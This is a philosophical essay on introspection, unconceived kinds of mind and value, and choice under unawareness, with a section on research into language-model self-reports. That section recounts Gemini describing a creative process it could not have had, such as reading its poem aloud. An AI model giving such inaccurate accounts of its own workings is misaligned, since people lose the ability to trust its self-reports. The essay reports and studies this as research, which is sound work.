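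A system that introspects to control itself needs only the information that helps it do so. The same warning light on a car's dashboard may come on for a loose fuel cap or a failing engine part. The driver learns that she should go to a garage, but she would be wrong to conclude that her car can have only one kind of fault. If human introspection evolved to help people act and get along with each other, it may similarly group very different states together. We might then miss dimensions of our own minds as well as of other creatures' minds.

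Introspection can also go wrong when a mind changes. A speedometer calculates a car's speed from how fast the wheels turn, and it is calibrated for wheels of a certain size. With wheels 10 per cent larger, it will show 50 miles an hour when the car is doing 55, and the driver cannot tell from the dial that it is wrong. Suppose Maria accepts the engineers' offer of a magnetic sense. Her introspection developed without such a sense, so she might report feeling pressure on her forehead when she faces north, much as blind walkers reported feeling walls on their faces. She could then be having a new kind of experience and sincerely describing it as a familiar one.

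Sloman warns against assuming that we understand a mental concept because we can recognise examples of it in ourselves. Everyone has seen a flash and heard a bang at the same time, but this didn't give people a clear understanding of simultaneity. They learned from Einstein's physics how much they had missed.

### What language models report about themselves

Researchers can check some of a language model's self-reports, because they can set or measure many of its internal states. But the models learned to talk about inner states mostly from human writing. Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. This definition, like Kammerer and Frankish's, leaves open whether anything is conscious.

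In late 2024 Comșa and Shanahan asked a version of Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It wrote six lines of verse and said it had brainstormed, pictured a herd on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. One could interpret other parts of the account more charitably, since the model presumably did represent the typical features of elephants. But Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was probably imitating how human writers talk about their work, so the report wasn't introspective.

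For their second case they chose a state that humans don't have. A language model picks each word at random from a range of candidates, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly it favours them. If one word is $r$ times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, then at a temperature of $T$ it is

$$r^{1/T}$$

times as likely. A word that is 9 times as likely as its rival at the default setting of 1 is 81 times as likely at 0.5, but only about 4.3 times as likely at 1.5. Low temperatures therefore produce predictable text and high ones produce strange text.

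Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model to estimate its sampling temperature, which it can't look up. It usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes treated the question as being about body temperature. They then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the result. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "high". Both answers were right, but others were wrong, and they didn't measure how often the model succeeded.

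They count the successful answers as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. But anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess, as Siyuan Song and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). They argue that introspection should give a system more reliable knowledge of its own states than an outsider could get with the same effort or less, and the models they tested on temperature didn't meet this standard. One could reply that people also learn about themselves from the outside, as when a man hears himself shouting and realises that he is angry. If that is introspection, the model's guess may be too, even though it is no better than a stranger's.

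Other researchers have tested whether models have an advantage over outsiders in predicting their own behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict both their own behaviour and that of other models in hypothetical situations. According to Comșa and Shanahan, the models predicted their own behaviour better, but the difference was small and disappeared on longer tasks.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested more directly whether an internal state can cause a report. He first found the pattern of activity that a word produces in a model. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought, and what the thought was about. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, even with the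 most favourable settings. Its correct reports were unlikely to be mere imitation, because nothing in the conversation mentioned the word. Even so, a model could detect such a pattern without experiencing anything.

Lindsey could mark an answer as right because he had chosen a pattern that corresponds to a human word. If a model had a state with no counterpart in human life, the writing it learned from would contain no word for it. The model might leave the state out of its reports or give it the name of the nearest human feeling, and this kind of experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake. Models can talk about their temperature setting, which has no human counterpart, only because engineers invented it, named it and wrote about its effects.

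### The Copernican argument

There may be general reasons to expect minds elsewhere, even if nobody can list the ways minds differ. Since Copernicus, astronomers have assumed that the Earth has no favoured position in the universe unless they have evidence that it does. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply the same assumption to consciousness.

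Schwitzgebel and Pober consider creatures that, like humans, pursue complicated goals, communicate and cooperate. If such creatures evolve even once in every billion galaxies, they have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober think it would be suspiciously lucky if all of them built spaceships and seemed to love poetry, but only humans and perhaps a few others were conscious. So if we met such aliens, we should assume they were conscious until we had a specific reason to doubt it. Running on hydraulics instead of neurons wouldn't be reason enough, but an inability to learn flexibly might be.

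Suppose there are 1,000 such species and humans are a random one. Humans were certain to be conscious if all of the species are, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if just one is. Our being conscious therefore favours the first possibility over the second by 1,000 to 1, but over the possibility that 100 species are conscious by only 10 to 1. Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that humans wouldn't have been very lucky in that last case. They add that if some of these species weren't conscious, we should expect a striking difference to explain why.

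This calculation assumes that we could have found ourselves to be an unconscious species, but an unconscious species can't find itself to be anything, at least not in the sense that matters here. If only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, then anyone who wonders will be conscious, however rare consciousness is, and the 1,000 to 1 ratio becomes 1 to 1.

Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we could count any creature that behaves in these sophisticated ways as an observer, since we might rely on its reports of a distant supernova without knowing whether it was conscious. They also argue that an alien studying all these species from outside would have no reason to single out humans. This is a good argument against assuming from the start that humans are exceptional, but it doesn't restore the odds of 1,000 to 1, because the alien can't see that humans are conscious. The Copernican principle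 is therefore better as a starting assumption, which is how Schwitzgebel and Pober present it, than as evidence.

They make an exception for mimics. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs because birds avoid the toxic monarchs, so a viceroy's wings are poor evidence that it is toxic. A toy says "hello" because children like it, not because it wants to greet anyone. Chatbots similarly produce human-sounding sentences because their makers modelled them on human writing for human readers. Such sentences are weak evidence that a chatbot is conscious, though they don't show that it isn't. Schwitzgebel predicts in *AI and Consciousness* that people will make thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

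Mimicry also makes unfamiliar states harder to discover, because a machine that learned to sound human would sound human whether it had human feelings, no feelings, or something we have no name for.

### Languages and hydrogen

Schwitzgebel and Pober start from something humans have and infer that others probably have it too. This reasoning can't identify a property that humans lack. It also applies most directly to creatures that behave much as we do, so it gives little reason to expect minds with no recognisable goals or communication.

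Schwitzgebel and Pober mention Geoffrey Lee's idea that aliens might have properties of their own that matter as much as consciousness. In that case, they would apply the Copernican principle to the whole group of properties and say that humans are probably not the only species to have one of them. But this conclusion assumes that there are several such properties, and doesn't give us a reason to think so.

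Even if humans are typical, we still can't tell whether other kinds of consciousness exist. No language is the mother tongue of even a fifth of humanity, so an ordinary person grows up speaking a language that most people don't. Human consciousness could likewise be one ordinary kind among many. But Earth is also an ordinary planet, and its hydrogen is the same as hydrogen everywhere else, so consciousness could instead be uniform. The Copernican principle is compatible with both possibilities, because humans would be unexceptional in either case. Sloman's work gives some reason to expect variety in what minds can do, since different architectures support different states, but this variety might not extend to what their experiences are like.

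One could also apply the principle to the charts. Suppose each of the thousand species charts the possible minds, using the concepts its own kind of mind allows. If minds differ in fifty ways and a typical species can conceive of only twenty, humans would have to be very lucky to have conceived of all fifty. But if minds differ in only twenty ways, and any intelligent species can discover them, our chart could be complete without luck.

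## How much probability to leave for kinds nobody has conceived

An ethicist who has looked for a further kind of value and found none can use the rule for failed attempts to decide how far to lower the probability that one exists, but the rule doesn't supply the starting probability. If his list contains pleasure, knowledge and friendship, he has to decide how much probability to set aside for a kind that isn't on it. Anyone who charts possible minds has to do the same for dimensions missing from the chart.

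A person should leave some probability for kinds nobody has conceived. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds they start with, so if those odds are zero, they stay zero and no evidence could ever change the person's mind.

### Counting unseen species

Biologists often want to know how many species they have missed. In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a biologist has caught 200 beetles, and six kinds turned up only once, the chance that the next beetle is of a new kind is about

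$$\frac{6}{200} = 0.03.$$

To see why, suppose she picks one of her 200 beetles at random and checks whether the other 199 include its kind. Six of the beetles have no match among the others, so she has a 3 per cent chance of picking one of those. The next beetle she catches should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

This doesn't tell her how many kinds remain. There may be one missing kind that makes up 3 per cent of the beetles in the forest, or 300 that make up a hundredth of a per cent each. In 1984 the Taiwanese statistician Anne Chao published an estimate of the number of kinds, which also uses how many the biologist has seen exactly twice. If she has found 40 kinds, six of them once and three of them twice, the estimate is

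$$40 + \frac{6^2}{2 \times 3} = 46.$$

Suppose all the rarer kinds are equally rare, so that each should turn up about $m$ times in 200 catches. Probability theory then implies that there are about $m$ times as many kinds seen once as kinds never seen, and $m/2$ times as many seen twice as seen once. She saw six kinds once and three twice, so $m$ is 1 and about six kinds remain unseen. If some kinds are much rarer than others, she is most likely to have missed the rarest, and the true number will be higher, so Chao's figure estimates the minimum.

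Both methods count only kinds that the biologist could have caught. If she uses a lamp at night, she will never catch a beetle that flies only by day, and her estimates will be the same whether the forest contains no such beetles or 500 kinds of them.

One could apply these methods to value by recording which kinds of value appear in each of 200 works of ethics. But ethicists read each other, so their lists aren't independent observations. And if every kind on the lists appears dozens of times, both methods estimate that none is missing. Sextus's man without sight or hearing would get the same estimate, because he has met every kind of quality he knows (smells, tastes and textures) thousands of times. He can safely predict that the next quality he perceives will be of a familiar kind, but he can't infer that there are no colours.

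### A model with no room for the unknown

Economists face a similar problem when they study contracts, because people often sign them without foreseeing something that matters. Economists usually represent uncertainty with a list of *states*, each a complete description of how the world might be. In these models, a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) prove in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such models cannot represent someone who has never thought of a possibility.

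One of their examples is a man who is having a house built and never thinks that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he has never considered the question. Similarly, a doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS, in the sense that she had never thought there might be such a disease. If she had heard of it but not understood it, she would have known there was something she didn't know.

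Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

1. If someone is unaware of a possibility, he doesn't know that it holds, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know this.
2. Nobody knows that he is unaware of a specific possibility. He may know that there is *something* he is unaware of, but not that it is the driveway rule.
3. If someone is unaware of a possibility, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

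Suppose the man is unaware of the driveway rule. By the third requirement, he is also unaware of being unaware of it. By the first, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule. But by the second, the statement "he doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so he must know this statement. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for him never to have been unaware of the rule.

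If we drop the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, but keep the assumption that they know everything that follows from what they know, then anyone in the model who is unaware of a single possibility knows nothing.

The problem arises because the same list of states describes both how the world might be and how the man thinks it might be. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model that gives him his own separate states, in which "the city forbids the driveway" is neither true nor false. Some philosophers reply that the problem affects only one notion of awareness, and that standard models can represent others.

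An ethicist has the same problem if he divides all his probability among the theories of value he can state. Those probabilities add up to 1, so he leaves none for any other theory, even though he has not examined how likely further kinds of value are.

### None of the above

The simplest remedy is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, such as "some theory I haven't thought of is true", and give it some of the probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate.

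In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all hypothesis makes sense if it is meant to cover *every* remaining possibility. To understand it, a person would have to start with the set of all possibilities and subtract the ones she can describe, and it is hard to see how she could have any grasp of the whole set. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they therefore use a more modest *subjective* catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects she has left out.

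Their doubt is less of a problem for the claim that a list is missing some kind of value, because that claim doesn't require a survey of everything possible. Steele and Stefánsson also accept that people can assign probabilities to statements they can't spell out precisely. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work may consider the chance of "some unusual road incident" without listing possibilities such as crashes and swooping magpies.

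The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of the catch-all on how often a person has overlooked things before. For example, if something important that nobody had listed came up in 8 of an engineer's last 40 projects, she might leave 20 per cent for the catch-all in the next one. She should leave more if the next project uses a new technology, since people have often failed to foresee the effects of new technologies. Early industrialists didn't know their factories would change the climate.

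Ethicists have a much poorer record to use. Even if Hartmann was right that people have discovered new values over the centuries, those discoveries only help us estimate the probability of kinds that humans *could* conceive.

It is therefore better to keep two reserves. Suppose the ethicist gives a 75 per cent probability that his list is complete, 15 per cent that it lacks only kinds humans could conceive, and 10 per cent that it lacks some kind they couldn't. He then runs a search that would have a 60 per cent chance of finding a missing kind in the second case and no chance in the other two. If he finds nothing, the first reserve falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, but the second rises from 10 to about 11 per cent.

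He has no formula to show that the second reserve should have been 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30. If he chooses such a figure, he should treat it as a rough judgement and check whether any of his conclusions depend on it.

### When a new possibility turns up

When people think of a possibility they had missed, they have to give it some probability. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules possibilities out, and the remaining ones take over their probability in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose running this backwards. Columbus, for instance, presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or drown, but not that he might find a new continent. On their rule, when he became aware of this outcome, he should have given it some probability by reducing the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion.

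Suppose an ethicist gives a probability of 0.6 to the theory that only pleasure is good in itself, and 0.4 to the theory that pleasure and knowledge both are. He then thinks of a theory with a third kind of good and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old theories, so he multiplies their probabilities by 0.8:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48, \qquad 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

The first theory is still one and a half times as probable as the second. If he later rules out the new theory, ordinary Bayesian learning returns the old ones to 0.6 and 0.4.

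The rule gives no reason why the new theory should get 0.2. Karni and Vierø admit this, and answer that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it means the ethicist can't use the rule to decide how much probability to set aside *before* he thinks of anything new. If he had given 0.2 to a catch-all from the start and divided the rest in the same ratio, the two theories would already have had 0.48 and 0.32, and the new theory would have got its probability from the catch-all.

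Karni and Vierø (2016) consider people who expect to learn of things they cannot now imagine. They show how a person's choices could reveal how likely she thinks such a discovery is and how good or bad she expects it to be, even though what she is preparing for may not exist.

### Whether the ratio should stay fixed

Steele and Stefánsson think a reasonable person can break the rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just a warm friendship. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. Because this would give friends a reason to meet in secret, you should drop the old ratio and consider an affair less likely compared with a warm friendship.

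Their other examples are similar. When physicists learned of special relativity, they also changed their minds about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light, a question they already understood.

The ratio can change even when the new idea only divides the old possibilities more finely. Suppose you wonder whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy.

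One defence of the rule divides the change into two steps. You first add the surprise party to the possibilities you consider, keeping the old ratio, and then notice that the party would explain what you saw. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an odd kind of learning, because nothing happens between the steps to prompt it. One could answer that people often take time to see what a new idea implies, but then the rule applies only between hearing the suggestion and understanding why it matters. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different two-stage distinction. He argues that we need a theory of how someone's set of possibilities changes before we can say how her beliefs should extend to the new set.

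Karni also worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a version in which a discovery can rule out some old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson would keep the original rule when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare.

A new kind of value will often bear on the existing theories in this way. Suppose the ethicist favoured the pleasure theory mainly because every other good anyone could name seemed to reduce to pleasure. The third kind of good is a plausible example of one that doesn't. Even if he isn't convinced by it, it weakens his reason for preferring the pleasure theory, so the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 should change.

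### Choosing a sense nobody has had

Maria, whom engineers have offered a sense of magnetic north, has to decide as well as form beliefs. The standard rule, in the version that *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) sets out, gives each act $A$ the value

$$V(A) = \sum_{S} p(S)\,U(AS),$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability of a state $S$ and $U(AS)$ is how good the outcome would be if she chose $A$ in that state. She should then choose an act with the highest value.

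The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that someone in Maria's position can't fill in the values of $U$, because an outcome's value depends partly on what it is like to live through it, and Maria can't know what the new sense would be like until she has it. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person has to have it to know what it is like. Her example, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is tasting a durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear. An experience can also be *personally transformative*, which means that it changes what someone cares about. Falling in love is both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

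A common reply is that the rule was designed for uncertainty, so Maria doesn't have to know what the sense is like. She needs only a rough idea of how good or bad it might be, and how likely each possibility is. Chan (2016) reports in *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle* that philosophers were quick to give this reply.

For a durian, she could get this from other people. If 60 out of 100 people with tastes like hers rated the fruit at 10 and the rest rated it at −10, its expected value for her would be

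$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2,$$

although she still had no idea how it tasted. Paul considers such testimony insufficient, because it doesn't convey the taste or how Maria herself would value it. It doesn't convey the taste, but it can be good evidence of whether she would enjoy it, as reviews are for a film she hasn't seen.

If an experience changes the people who have it, their testimony has the same weakness as the verdicts of Mill's experienced judges. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. His minions all tell you to accept, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want. Nobody could testify about a sense that no human has ever had.

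The other reply is that Maria can value the discovery itself. Paul similarly suggests that people may choose such an experience to find out what it is like, whether or not they expect to enjoy it. Steele and Stefánsson give the milder example of a film festival. Part of its appeal is discovering genres you have never heard of, yet people can still compare going with staying at home.

Curiosity gives Maria a reason she can understand in advance. But discovering a new form of misery would also satisfy her curiosity, and she might reasonably prefer not to know.

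### When unknown goods and bads cancel

Suppose Maria prefers accepting the sense by $d$ units, judging by everything she can describe. Let $q$ be the probability of the catch-all, and let $u$ be how much better accepting would be on average if something she hasn't thought of turned out to matter. Accepting is then better overall by

$$(1-q)\,d + q\,u.$$

If accepting is equally likely to bring unknown goods and unknown bads, and they are equally large, $u$ is zero. The first term has the same sign as $d$ as long as $q$ is less than 1, so she should make the same choice whether she leaves 5 per cent or 50 per cent for unknown kinds. The size of the reserve matters to her choice only if she has a reason to expect more unknown good than bad from accepting, or the reverse.

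Having no idea whether it does doesn't tell her that both sides are equal. But past surprises give her no general reason to favour either side, because some have supported the choices people made and others have counted against them. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over coal didn't know that burning coal warms the planet, which was one of the best reasons for their choice. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water.

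Sometimes there is evidence about whether $u$ is positive or negative. Steele and Stefánsson discuss proposals to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer this in every case she can describe and still refuse because of outcomes she can't describe. If $d$ is 10 and $q$ is 0.1, she should refuse only if $u$ is below −90. She could defend a negative $u$ by pointing out that farms and cities are adapted to the current climate, so an unforeseen change is more likely to do harm than good. But this reason concerns familiar harms, such as hunger, and nobody has a comparable reason to expect unknown *kinds* of value to be mostly bad or mostly good.

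Very large stakes don't remove the need for evidence. A tiny chance of an unknown good a million times better than any human pleasure isn't enough to decide the matter, because there could also be an unknown bad a million times worse than any human pain.

A risk-averse person may still decline when $u$ is zero, because she minds a possible loss more than she wants an equal gain. She does the same with known goods and bads, so her attitude doesn't depend on a special view about the unknown.

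Being able to stop is a better reason for treating them unequally. Suppose Maria thinks that the new sense is equally likely to be worth 10 units a day or −10. If she has to keep it for 100 days, its expected value is zero. If she can switch it off after the first day, she will keep it only if it is good, so the expected value is

$$0.5 \times 1000 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 495.$$

The possible goods and bads are the same size in both cases, but a switch lets her keep the good and limit the bad. Bostrom's case for exploring new ways of living is therefore much stronger for experiments that people can end than for permanent changes.

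A switch helps only if Maria can tell that something is wrong and still wants to stop. She might never notice something bad that didn't affect her experience, and the sense might change her values. Blackford (2021) similarly says in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement, or technology that takes human abilities far beyond their present limits, would change the standards by which people later judged whether it had been worthwhile. He thinks we may have to decide by our present values, though these include some willingness to let them change. He sees some reason to proceed step by step, even for people who hope enhancement will transform humanity.
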